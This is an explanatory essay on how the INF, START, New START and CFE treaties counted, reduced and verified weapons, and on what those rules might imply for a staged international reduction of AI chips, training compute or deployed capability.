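# Phased reductions in the INF, START, New START and CFE treaties as models for reducing AI

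## The four treaties and the idea of a staged AI reduction

An arms reduction treaty obliges states to cut weapons they already hold. Four such treaties, signed between 1987 and 2010, required large cuts by fixed dates: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), its successor New START, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). Each set limits for the parties to reach and rules for counting weapons, removing the surplus and checking the result.

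Some researchers and politicians want international limits on artificial intelligence, and the four treaties are the most detailed record of how rival states have reduced their arsenals in steps. An AI drawdown is an agreed, staged reduction in AI chips, the scale of AI training or the AI capability in use. No treaty requires one, and most published proposals would cap or halt AI development instead. Comparing the treaties with an AI drawdown therefore relies largely on inference from how the treaties worked.

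### The treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It entered into force on 1 June 1988, when it became binding and its deadlines began to run. Both states agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and never to hold them again. The final limit, which applies once the reduction period is over, was therefore zero. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by the deadline of 1 June 1991. About half of these, 430 American and 979 Soviet missiles, were in storage or otherwise not deployed, so clearing the launch sites would not have been enough. The treaty had no end date. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying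 a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied.

START covered strategic weapons, the long-range systems with which each side could strike the other's homeland: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 31 July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Its strategic weapons were on the soil of Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and a protocol signed in Lisbon in May 1992 made all four parties to the treaty alongside the United States. START did not enter into force until 5 December 1994. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* gives the final limits for each side as 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 "accountable" warheads. The treaty attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile or bomber, and the parties added up those numbers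 regardless of how many warheads a particular weapon carried. Of the 6,000, no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles, with sub-limits of 1,540 for heavy ICBMs and 1,100 for mobile ones. The parties had seven years to make the reductions and finished by the deadline of 5 December 2001. START expired in December 2009.

New START followed, with only the United States and Russia as parties. They signed it on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes three limits for each side: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. The warhead total included every warhead actually on a missile, while each bomber counted as one. Both parties again had seven years to meet the limits, and did so by 5 February 2018. The treaty allowed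 only one extension, which ran out on 5 February 2026.

According to the Congressional Research Service, critics argued in 2010 that Russia would probably have reduced its forces even without New START. If they were right, the fact that the reductions were completed on time is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it appears. An AI reduction could not rely on a similar existing decline, because companies are still adding chips every year and the agreement itself would have to reverse the trend.

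The CFE Treaty covered conventional weapons and had far more parties. The members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, and the number of parties later reached 30. It set the same ceilings for each bloc in five categories of weapons, known as treaty-limited equipment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research organisation in Washington, lists the ceilings as 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, a total of 78,800 for each bloc. The ceilings applied between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and no single country could hold more than about a third of the equipment in that area. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successors agreed at Tashkent in May 1992 how to divide the Soviet allowance.

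The CFE states had 40 months to reach their limits, in three phases. They counted from July 1992, when they began applying the treaty provisionally, rather than from its formal entry into force on 9 November 1992, so the deadline fell in November 1995. By then they had removed more than 50,000 items, although some states missed some of their limits. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended theirs.

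| | INF | START | New START | CFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | United States and Soviet Union, later its successors | United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | United States, Russia | NATO and former Warsaw Pact states, later 30 parties |
| Signed | December 1987 | July 1991 | April 2010 | November 1990 |
| Entry into force | June 1988 | December 1994 | February 2011 | November 1992 (provisional from July 1992) |
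| Object of the limits | Ground-launched missiles, 500–5,500 km | Strategic missiles, bombers and their attributed warheads | Strategic missiles, launchers, bombers and deployed warheads | Five categories of conventional equipment in Europe |
| Final limits | Zero | 1,600 delivery vehicles; 6,000 attributed warheads per side | 700 deployed delivery vehicles; 800 launchers and bombers; 1,550 warheads per side | 78,800 items per bloc, divided among five categories |
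| Reduction period | 3 years | 7 years | 7 years | 40 months |
| From signature to deadline | 3 years 6 months | 10 years 4 months | 7 years 10 months | 5 years |
| Result | 2,692 missiles destroyed | Limits met on time | Limits met on time | More than 50,000 items removed; some limits missed |
| End | US withdrawal, 2019 | Expired 2009 | Expired 2026 | Russian withdrawal, 2023 |

The time between signature and deadline matters more for AI than it did for missiles. A missile the Soviet Union held in 1991 was still much the same weapon ten years later. AI chipmakers release a faster generation every year or two, so if an AI agreement took as long as START to go from signature to deadline, it would end up covering chips several generations newer than any its negotiators had seen.

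### Chips, compute and models

AI systems run on specialised processors, usually called AI chips, which companies install in data centres by the thousand. Analysts often measure a mix of different chips in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. A newer chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two.

Compute means the computing work used to train and run AI systems, or the capacity for that work. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 (a million billion) of these a second in the number format common in AI work.

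Training produces a model. The chips process a very large body of text, images or other data and gradually adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts that data well. The finished numbers are the model weights, which are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. A developer does a model's main training once, while inference happens every time someone uses the model.

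The total compute of a training run is a product of four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × time in seconds

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days and runs them at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The run uses 10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could reach the same total with 2,500 chips in 360 days.

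A model's capability depends on more than the total compute used to train it. Researchers keep improving model design, data selection and training methods, which raises the capability that a given amount of compute yields. This ratio of capability to compute is called algorithmic efficiency. Nuclear weapons designers also improved their weapons, but no better technique let a state deliver ten warheads on a missile built for one.

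### Three things an agreement could reduce

An AI drawdown could reduce the stock of chips, the scale of training, or the capability in use. Removing chips from service most resembles what the four treaties did, because a chip is a manufactured object that an inspector can find and count. To reduce the scale of training, states would lower in steps the maximum number of FLOP that a developer may use to train one model. To reduce the capability in use, states would have developers withdraw their strongest models, restrict the tasks those models may perform, or run fewer copies of them.

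A cut in one of the three does not necessarily reduce the others. In the worked example, a quarter of the chips can complete the same training run if the developer waits four times as long. A rule that removed three chips in four would make the largest runs slower and easier to notice, but it would not make them smaller unless the agreement also limited their length or total compute. Destroying chips also leaves existing model weights intact, so the remaining chips can still run the strongest model already trained, though for fewer users at a time.

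A fixed ceiling on training compute would not hold AI capability steady the way a fixed ceiling on tanks held their number steady, because algorithms become more efficient. If algorithmic efficiency doubles while the permitted training compute falls by half, the best model a developer may lawfully train stays about as capable as before. The ceiling would have to fall faster than efficiency rises to reduce capability at all. Developers can also spend more compute on inference, by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which a ceiling on training does not restrict.

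Withdrawing models from use is the quickest of the three measures to carry out and to undo. The developer keeps the installed chips and the stored weights, so it could restore the service within hours. The INF parties faced a comparable problem with stored missiles, and solved it by destroying them along with the deployed ones. That solution is much weaker for weights, because deleting one copy of a file gives no assurance that the other copies are gone.

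A country's stock of chips is a poor guide to the compute its companies can use, because they can rent capacity abroad. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* explains that Chinese organisations have rented computing capacity in foreign data centres without buying the restricted chips inside them. The US Commerce Department has brought in new restrictions on the practice. The CFE Treaty counted tanks by where they stood, which made sense because a tank in Siberia posed little immediate threat to Germany. Location matters less for compute, since a data centre on another continent is nearly as useful to its customers as one next door.

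START limited both delivery vehicles and the warheads attributed to them, so that neither side could make up for having fewer missiles by fitting more warheads to each. An AI agreement might partly address the same problem by pairing a ceiling on chips with a ceiling on training compute. This parallel is an inference from START's structure, and it is imperfect because a missile can lift only so much, while nobody has established a comparable limit on the performance that better methods can get from a chip.

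### Who wants limits, and who doubts the comparison

Calls for international limits on AI come mostly from people who fear that developers will lose control of systems more capable than humans. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies this risk, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and verify compliance by tracking chips. The draft relies mainly on this cap and, unlike START, sets no timetable of successive cuts.

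Politicians have asked for blunter measures. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic US representative, who wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. She was responding to a November 2026 essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Wang asked researchers to leave their "default path" but did not call for a ban.

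Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two specialists in military technology, reject the nuclear model in their 2025 essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while a nuclear weapon is one kind of device made from scarce material. The objection is strongest against cutting the stock of chips, since the chips that train a dangerous model can also serve hospitals and banks. The CFE Treaty partly answers it, because under that treaty states reduced common, non-nuclear equipment, such as tanks, that many countries held in the tens of thousands. But no company's revenue depended on keeping those tanks in service, whereas a government that agreed to retire AI chips would be retiring some of its industry's most valuable equipment.

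### Where the US-China talks stand

The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a drawdown without both governments would leave much of the world's AI capacity untouched. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to establish a standing dialogue and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

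The White House's announcement refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese State Council's refers to an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The difference is harmless in a promise to exchange views, but it would matter in a treaty, which has to define what it limits.

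The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, set out the agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expects the two countries to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other to serious incidents. These subjects do not include quantities of chips or compute. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the talks included a promise of closer cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no breakthrough, and the meeting came days after Washington had tightened its controls on chip exports. Those controls do restrict the supply of chips, but only China's, and they are meant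 to preserve an American lead.

Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and according to TechRadar neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump's own position is unclear. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but that same week he told Fox News that he and Xi both want AI regulation for safety and will work on reasonable rules, as reported in The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

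The two governments confirmed 27 November for the next session of the dialogue and expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News).

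## How the treaties turned weapons into numbers

Before two governments can hold each other to a ceiling of 6,000 warheads, they have to agree on how many warheads each of them has. The negotiators of the four treaties counted large objects that the other side could see for itself. They wrote counting rules, which fix how many units each object adds to a party's total, whatever it actually carries. None of the treaties required inspectors to open every weapon.

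Silos, missile submarines and bombers are big enough for satellites to photograph, and each takes months or years to build. Warheads are hidden inside missiles, and spares are kept in guarded bunkers. Inspectors who examined every warhead would also learn a good deal about warhead design. START's negotiators therefore counted launchers and attributed a number of warheads to each. Earlier negotiations over forces in Central Europe had counted soldiers, and the two sides argued about the count for years.

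### Counting soldiers in Vienna

In October 1973, twelve NATO and seven Warsaw Pact states opened talks in Vienna on what the West called Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR). The talks covered troops in West and East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The West proposed the same ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops for each alliance. The size of each side's cut then depended on how many troops it started with, and the two sides could not agree on those starting numbers.

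According to Brady's *Negotiating European Security* (1981), the East reported 805,000 Warsaw Pact ground troops in the area in June 1976, while Western estimates were more than 150,000 higher. To reach the ceiling of 700,000, the Pact would have to withdraw 105,000 men on its own figure and more than 260,000 on the Western one. NATO would have to withdraw 91,000, which implies that it started with 791,000. On Eastern data, the Pact therefore had only about 14,000 more men than NATO. In December 1976 NATO claimed that the gap was more than 150,000, as NZPA-Reuter's *Vienna talks on troop levels adjourned* reported, so nearly all of the imbalance it wanted to remove consisted of men whom the East did not count.

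Different counting rules may explain the gap. According to Brady, the West counted everyone in army uniform, while the East counted everyone doing a job that normally belongs to ground forces. A uniformed engineer who spent the year building civilian roads might count under the Western rule but not the Eastern one. Both rules are defensible, and nobody could settle the matter from satellite photographs. The West asked for figures broken down by division. The East replied that the issue was bogus, since in its view the two sides were already equal, and that the West was using it to extract intelligence. When both sides updated their figures in 1980, the gap was still about 150,000.

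The data dispute alone was enough to prevent the agreement the West wanted, because the two sides could not schedule cuts to a common ceiling without an agreed starting point. The East accepted the common ceiling in 1978, but only if the West accepted Eastern data. In December 1979 the West proposed a much smaller first step, a withdrawal of 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet troops, but even that depended on agreed figures for American and Soviet forces.

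The dispute over figures is less convincing as the full explanation for fifteen years of failure. The two sides also disagreed about verification and about whether to cap each country separately, which the East wanted mainly to limit the West German army. Neither side had a strong motive to reach an agreement. The Nixon administration used the talks as an argument against senators who wanted to bring American troops home, and the East took part in exchange for Western attendance at a separate conference on European security. Jonathan Dean, an American diplomat who served at the talks, says NATO made a "classic arms control mistake" by trying to solve its own military problems through larger cuts on the other side. Christoph Bluth, who worked from newly opened archives, finds that the Pact sought to preserve its advantages while constraining West Germany. That aim gave the Pact little reason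 to clear up figures that hid its advantage.

The talks closed on 2 February 1989, and *Lessons from Failure*, a book chapter about them, says they will probably rank as the "most resounding failure" of postwar arms control. The CFE talks, which used equipment as their unit, opened the following month and produced a treaty in twenty months. The new unit may not explain this success, because the politics changed at the same time. Richard Falkenrath, in *CFE Treaty*, mainly credits the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who was willing to overrule his general staff. The Pact had also published new force figures in January 1989. They still differed significantly from NATO's, but one American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* thought they were "in the right ballpark".

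The CFE states later also limited troops, under a separate act of July 1992, and by 1996 they had cut their personnel by 1.2 million, according to the review document that NTI reproduces. Governments could therefore count soldiers when they wanted to, but soldiers were still a poor unit for rivals who did not trust each other, because an army can change a soldier's duties or uniform in a day.

### Attributed warheads

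START's negotiators avoided that kind of argument by agreeing the numbers in advance. Article III, as printed in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, sets out the calculation. Each party counted the other's deployed launchers of a given type, took each launcher to hold one missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads attributed to that type of missile:

attributed warheads = deployed launchers of each type × warheads attributed to that type, added up over all types

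Removing a missile from its silo did not lower the total, because the silo still counted as full. For missile types that existed in 1991, the parties listed the number of warheads attributed to each type in a memorandum attached to the treaty. In most cases, according to the Congressional Research Service, this was the largest number of warheads with which the owner had tested that type. A party could lower the number for a few types by downloading, which means reducing the number of warheads a missile carries or counts as carrying.

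Article V prohibited each side from deploying a missile with more reentry vehicles than its attributed number, or with more than ten. A reentry vehicle is the cone-shaped shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere, and each one counted as one warhead. Inspectors had to confirm only that a deployed missile carried no more than its attributed number. If both sides complied, the START total for ballistic missiles could be higher than the number of warheads actually deployed on them, but not lower.

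A party might also have tried to keep a missile out of the count by taking it apart. Article VII of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) prevented this by counting the longest stage of a ballistic missile, or the airframe of a cruise missile, as a complete missile. START did the same with the first stage of a missile stored in pieces.

### One item defines its type

Under the INF Treaty, if a party had flight-tested or deployed one missile to deliver a weapon, every missile of that type counted as a weapon. START kept this rule and applied it more widely. A launcher that had once held a certain type of missile counted as a launcher for that type. If one bomber carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all bombers of its type counted as equipped for them, except any that were visibly different.

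Without the type rule, a government could have called half its missiles research rockets, and the other side would have had to examine each one to check the claim. The rule moved the burden of proof to the owner. A state that wanted to exempt some of its bombers had to make them distinguishable from the rest and show the difference to the other side's inspectors.

The parties set stricter rules for weapons they already had. Any type of long-range cruise missile first tested from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988 counted as nuclear, whatever its warhead. A type first tested later could be exempt from the limits if it was non-nuclear and distinguishable from the nuclear ones.

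Tests can mislead when the owner chooses how to run them, and the INF Treaty's range rules allowed for this. The treaty defined the range of a new type of ballistic missile as the longest distance it had flown in a test. It defined the range of a new type of cruise missile as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, so a party could not get a long-range cruise missile classed as permitted by testing it only on short flights.

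### New missiles and the 40 per cent rule

START's memorandum gave no number for a missile designed after 1991. Under Article III, such a missile counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles its owner had flight-tested it with. Simulated releases counted too, so a missile that released three reentry vehicles and then went through the motions of releasing five more counted as tested with eight. The other side could check this from the missile's telemetry, the technical data it radios back in flight. The treaty required each party to broadcast that data openly and hand over recordings, except for a small annual quota of tests.

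A state could still have tested a powerful missile with only a few warheads and loaded more in a crisis. The 40 per cent rule addressed this by setting a minimum based on throw-weight, which is roughly the weight a missile can carry towards its target. The attributed number could not be lower than the nearest whole number below this result:

0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type

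Suppose a new missile has a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms, and its owner tests it with three reentry vehicles of 300 kilograms each. Forty per cent of the throw-weight is 1,600 kilograms, and dividing by 300 gives 5.3, so the missile counts as carrying five warheads even though it was tested with only three. Under this formula, a new missile with a single warhead counted as one only if its reentry vehicle weighed at least a fifth of the throw-weight.

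The 40 per cent rule covered new missiles with one reentry vehicle, and those with several if the front section that held them used an existing design. For a fundamentally new front section, the parties had to agree in a joint commission whether the rule applied. Until they agreed, the tested number stood. The negotiators could not write a formula for a technology that did not exist yet, so they limited how often the question could arise by allowing each side no more than two new types with such a section.

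### When a new weapon starts to count

It isn't obvious when a weapon under construction becomes a weapon, so under START each one began to count at an event that an outsider could observe. A missile began to count when it first left the factory, and a bomber when workers first brought the finished airframe out of the assembly building. A silo counted as holding a missile once its builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or twelve months after digging began if that came sooner. A submarine's launch tubes counted as full from the day the vessel first entered the water.

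These moments came early, often before the weapon could fire, so a state could not keep a group of almost finished silos out of the total and then complete them all at once. Under the twelve-month clause, a slow or suspended building project still counted toward the total.

### The bomber discount

START treated bombers far more leniently than missiles. Each of the first 150 American heavy bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads, though it could carry up to 20 of the missiles. Each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers counted as 8, though it could carry up to 16. Beyond those numbers, each bomber counted as the number of cruise missiles its type was equipped to carry. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although the Congressional Research Service notes that it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles.

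The usual argument for counting bombers leniently is that they take hours to reach their targets and their crews can turn back, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. A ballistic missile arrives in about half an hour, and nobody can recall it. Undercounting bombers gave each party a reason to keep more of its force in the slower weapon.

Under START, the United States could field 3,000 cruise missiles on 150 bombers, 20 on each, but count only 1,500 of them toward its limit of 6,000 warheads. If it filled the rest of the limit with 4,500 ballistic missile warheads, it could carry 7,500 warheads in all. The Soviet Union could field 2,880 cruise missiles on 180 bombers and count 1,440, so both sides had almost the same uncounted allowance.

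### New START's actual count

New START counted the warheads actually loaded on each ballistic missile instead of assigning a fixed number to each missile type, so two missiles of the same type could add different amounts to the total, and the numbers could change from month to month. Each side declared its own total and updated it every six months.

Up to ten times a year, each side could inspect one missile or three bombers at a base where the other had deployed them. The hosts first gave the inspectors a list of how many warheads each missile or bomber there carried. The inspectors then chose which to inspect at random and checked what they found against the list. If one missile in five carried an undeclared warhead, inspecting a single missile had a one-in-five chance of finding one.

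Inspectors using the same method on bombers would always have found zero warheads, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day. New START therefore counted each bomber as one warhead, a number that the Congressional Research Service calls arbitrary. A bomber that could carry 20 cruise missiles added 10 warheads to the START total and one to the New START total.

New START counted missile warheads more accurately than START, but it relied more on inspectors' access. Under START, a party could estimate the other's total from satellite images of its launchers and the agreed list of warheads attributed to each missile type. Under New START, it had to start from the other side's declaration and check a sample of it by inspection. The Congressional Research Service explains the change by the politics of 2010, when the two governments worried less about closing off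 ways to cheat and more about maintaining cooperation.

### CFE's lists of types and look-alikes

The CFE Treaty counted tanks individually, so it needed no attribution rules for them, but deciding what counted as a tank was difficult. The treaty text published by NTI defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes without fuel, ammunition or crew and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn through a full circle. A lighter vehicle with a gun of that size could fall under the ceiling for armoured combat vehicles if it weighed at least six tonnes.

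Definitions leave borderline cases, and the CFE states settled many of them with agreed lists of named types in the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Existing Types*, the protocol's main purpose was to list every type that came under the treaty. The lists include multi-purpose attack helicopters such as the British Lynx and the Soviet Mi-8. In general, every version of a listed helicopter counted, including those used for other work.

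The protocol also lists look-alikes. These vehicles share a troop carrier's chassis and resemble it from outside, but they have no gun of 20 millimetres or more and have been altered so that they cannot carry an infantry squad. Command vehicles in the Soviet BTR series are an example. Look-alikes did not count towards the ceilings, but states had to report them so that inspectors could check what they were. A joint group of all the parties could update the lists by consensus, without a treaty amendment that every state would have had to ratify.

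Some equipment was exempt because of what its owner was doing with it. Tanks still in manufacture, in museums or awaiting export did not count, and internal security forces could keep certain armoured vehicles outside the limits. Such exemptions invite abuse, so infantry fighting vehicles held by a state's security forces began to count once there were more than 1,000. The treaty also let any party demand an explanation if another reported unusually high exempt numbers for more than two years running.

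### One force under two rules

A hypothetical American force shows how far warhead counts under START and New START could differ. It has 100 missiles that each carry 4 warheads, though START attributes 8 to that type, and 50 bombers that each carry 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

| | Carried | START count | New START count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 50 bombers | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
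| Total | 1,400 | 1,300 | 450 |

START's total is 400 too high for the ballistic missiles and 500 too low for the bombers, so it is close to the true number only because the two errors nearly cancel. Under the same rules, a force with no bombers would count at twice its real size, and one with no ballistic missiles at half. New START's total is exact for the ballistic missiles but leaves out 950 of the bombers' 1,000 cruise missiles.

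On an ordinary day, however, the bombers would be empty and the force would carry 400 warheads, so New START's count of 450 would be more accurate. New START's count is close to the number of warheads the force carries in peacetime, while START's roughly measures how many it could carry after some preparation. If the owner took 400 warheads out of storage to fill the missiles to 8 each, New START's count would rise from 450 to 850. START's would stay at 1,300 because it already included the empty places on the missiles.

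### Accuracy and predictability

Attribution could also count weapons that were no longer there. The United States had removed Peacekeeper missiles from 50 silos by 2005 and Minuteman III missiles from another 50 by 2008. It had not destroyed the silos, so all 100 still counted under START as if they held missiles with their full number of warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service. The B-1 bomber counted too, although it no longer carried nuclear weapons. In the overview *START I Treaty*, Sokov calls the agreement "excessively complicated, cumbersome, and expensive" to continue.

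Defenders of such rules can answer that both governments needed predictable totals more than totals that matched the contents of every silo. A planner in Moscow who knew the American launchers and the attributed numbers could work out, years ahead, the largest missile force the treaty allowed. Sokov himself credits START with an indispensable role in keeping the strategic balance predictable and stable.

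The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which came between START and New START, capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at between 1,700 and 2,200 each without defining the term. The United States counted the warheads on its missiles and the bomber weapons stored near its bombers. Russia left bomber weapons out, arguing that none were on board. Each side could defend its figure as accurate, but the two figures measured different things.

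Predictability justifies errors only if they stay within known bounds. START's errors did, because the treaty capped the actual load of each missile and bomber, and because the bomber discount was worth nearly the same to both sides. An error that one party could enlarge after signing, without breaking any rule, would be much harder to accept.

### What made a good unit

The treaties' rules suggest that a good counting unit should be discrete, slow to build, visible, hard to copy and tied closely enough to military value, though none of the treaties lists these qualities.

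Missiles and tanks are discrete objects, so two people who count the same row get the same answer. When a weapon could be separated into parts, the negotiators had to add a rule, such as the one that counts a missile stage as a whole missile. Slow construction also mattered, because the parties to the nuclear treaties exchanged data every six months, and those figures would have been useless if a state could double its silos in three months.

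START needed extra measures for mobile missiles that it did not need for missiles in silos, because a missile on a truck can hide in a forest. The parties gave each mobile missile a unique identifier, confined its launcher to a small area in normal times and let inspectors watch the factory gates. Copying was hardly an issue for any of the weapons, since a state that had destroyed a missile could replace it only by building another, which takes a factory and leaves traces.

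In all four treaties, the counts only loosely reflected military value. Under the CFE treaty, an old tank counted the same as a new one, so a state could meet its limits by scrapping its worst equipment. Counting this way works as long as the gap between the best and worst items is modest, or changes slowly enough for both sides to allow for it.

The treaty texts don't discuss AI, so applying these tests to it is an inference, and the results are mixed. AI chips are discrete and hard to copy, but they are much smaller than missiles, and better algorithms keep changing how much each one can do. Model weights fail the copying test because they are easy to copy. The compute used in a training run is not a physical object, so an inspector would have to calculate it from records of which chips ran and for how long.

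## The starting inventory, from missiles to AI chips

Before two governments can cut an arsenal by half, they have to agree on how large it is. Suppose a state owns 1,000 missiles but declares only 800. Halving the declared stock means destroying 400, which leaves the state with 600, or 60 per cent of its real force. It would also keep 600 if it declared 1,200, because it would be allowed half of that number. Inspectors can catch exaggeration more easily than concealment, because they can ask to see every missile a state declares but not missiles they don't know about.

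A fixed ceiling removes the incentive to exaggerate the starting figure, because the final allowance doesn't depend on it. The other side still needs that figure to calculate how much must be removed and how much is left partway through. The Vienna troop talks stalled for years over the starting figure, even after both alliances had accepted the same ceiling.

### The INF inventory

The INF Treaty depended less on its starting count than a percentage cut would have, because its final limit was zero. Any missile found after the deadline would be a violation, however many the owner had declared. During the three years of destruction, though, each side needed to know whether the other was sending its whole force to the elimination sites or only the part it had chosen to declare.

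Negotiators settled the figures for each side's missiles, launchers and associated support equipment before the leaders signed the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. A memorandum to the treaty listed what each side possessed on 1 November 1987, five weeks before the signing. The list was seven months old when the treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, so each side had 30 days to send new figures for that date.

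Baseline inspections, which check each party's declared inventory, could begin 30 days after the treaty entered into force and had to end by day 90. Inspectors could visit every listed missile base and support facility except the factories that made the missiles. They could also enter the allied countries where either side had stationed missiles. From day 30, neither side could keep any of these missiles at a factory, so the uninspected factories were supposed to have none.

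Other rules kept the inventory accurate after the inspectors left. Neither side could build more of the missiles once the treaty was in force, so the totals could only fall. Each missile had to be in a listed area, at a listed facility or in transit between them, and transit could last no more than 25 days. A missile anywhere else was a violation in itself, and proving it did not require recounting the whole force. The owner had to report each transit and each elimination within 48 hours of its completion. The two sides also exchanged data on everything on the list every six months.

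The 1987 figures also set one of the treaty's interim limits. By the end of the first phase of reductions, ballistic missiles could not make up a larger share of a party's intermediate-range missiles than they did on 1 November 1987. A party that had overstated its ballistic missiles at the start could therefore have kept more of them for longer.

Inspectors had no right to visit sites that the other side had not listed, so the baseline inspections could not find missiles kept there. Each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence to look for them.

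### Equipment beyond the Urals

The CFE states exchanged figures when they signed the treaty on 19 November 1990. *Reduction Years*, a chapter in a history of the treaty, gives each alliance's holdings and reduction liability, the amount of equipment it had to remove to reach its limits.

| | NATO holdings | NATO reduction liability | Warsaw Pact holdings | Warsaw Pact reduction liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
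| Battle tanks | 25,091 | 5,949 | 33,191 | 13,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 34,453 | 4,631 | 42,949 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,620 | 2,334 | 26,953 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,939 | 0 | 8,372 | 1,572 |
| Combat helicopters | 1,736 | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Total | 87,839 | 12,914 | 113,166 | 34,665 |

NATO committed to remove more equipment than the treaty required because its members had set themselves lower ceilings. Most of that equipment had belonged to East Germany.

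The Eastern figures were much lower than Western governments had expected. Before the signing, the Soviet Union had moved more than 57,000 pieces of treaty-limited equipment east of the Ural Mountains, outside the area where the treaty applied. If it had all stayed, the Eastern liability would have been about 92,000 items instead of 34,665. The transfer didn't violate the treaty, which did not yet exist, but some states called it a circumvention and worried that Moscow could bring the equipment back quickly.

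Moscow had also reassigned some of the equipment west of the Urals to its naval infantry, its coastal defence forces and the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its long-range missiles. It then argued that the treaty did not cover these organisations. NATO replied that a tank inside the treaty area counted, whichever organisation it belonged to. The two disputes held up ratification for months.

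On 14 June 1991 the Soviet Union made two pledges that allowed ratification to go ahead. One, which was legally binding, limited its naval infantry and coastal defence forces to 933 tanks, 1,080 artillery pieces and 972 armoured combat vehicles. The Soviet Union also agreed to remove the same numbers from its forces as a whole, in addition to the reductions it already owed, with half coming from inside the treaty area and half from the east. The Strategic Rocket Forces kept 1,701 armoured personnel carriers without any matching reduction.

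In the other pledge, which was only politically binding, the Soviet Union promised to remove at least 14,500 pieces of the equipment already beyond the Urals, about a quarter of what it had moved. NATO could inspect every reduction inside the treaty area but could only watch those east of the Urals by satellite. The Soviet Union promised to make the work there easy to see from above.

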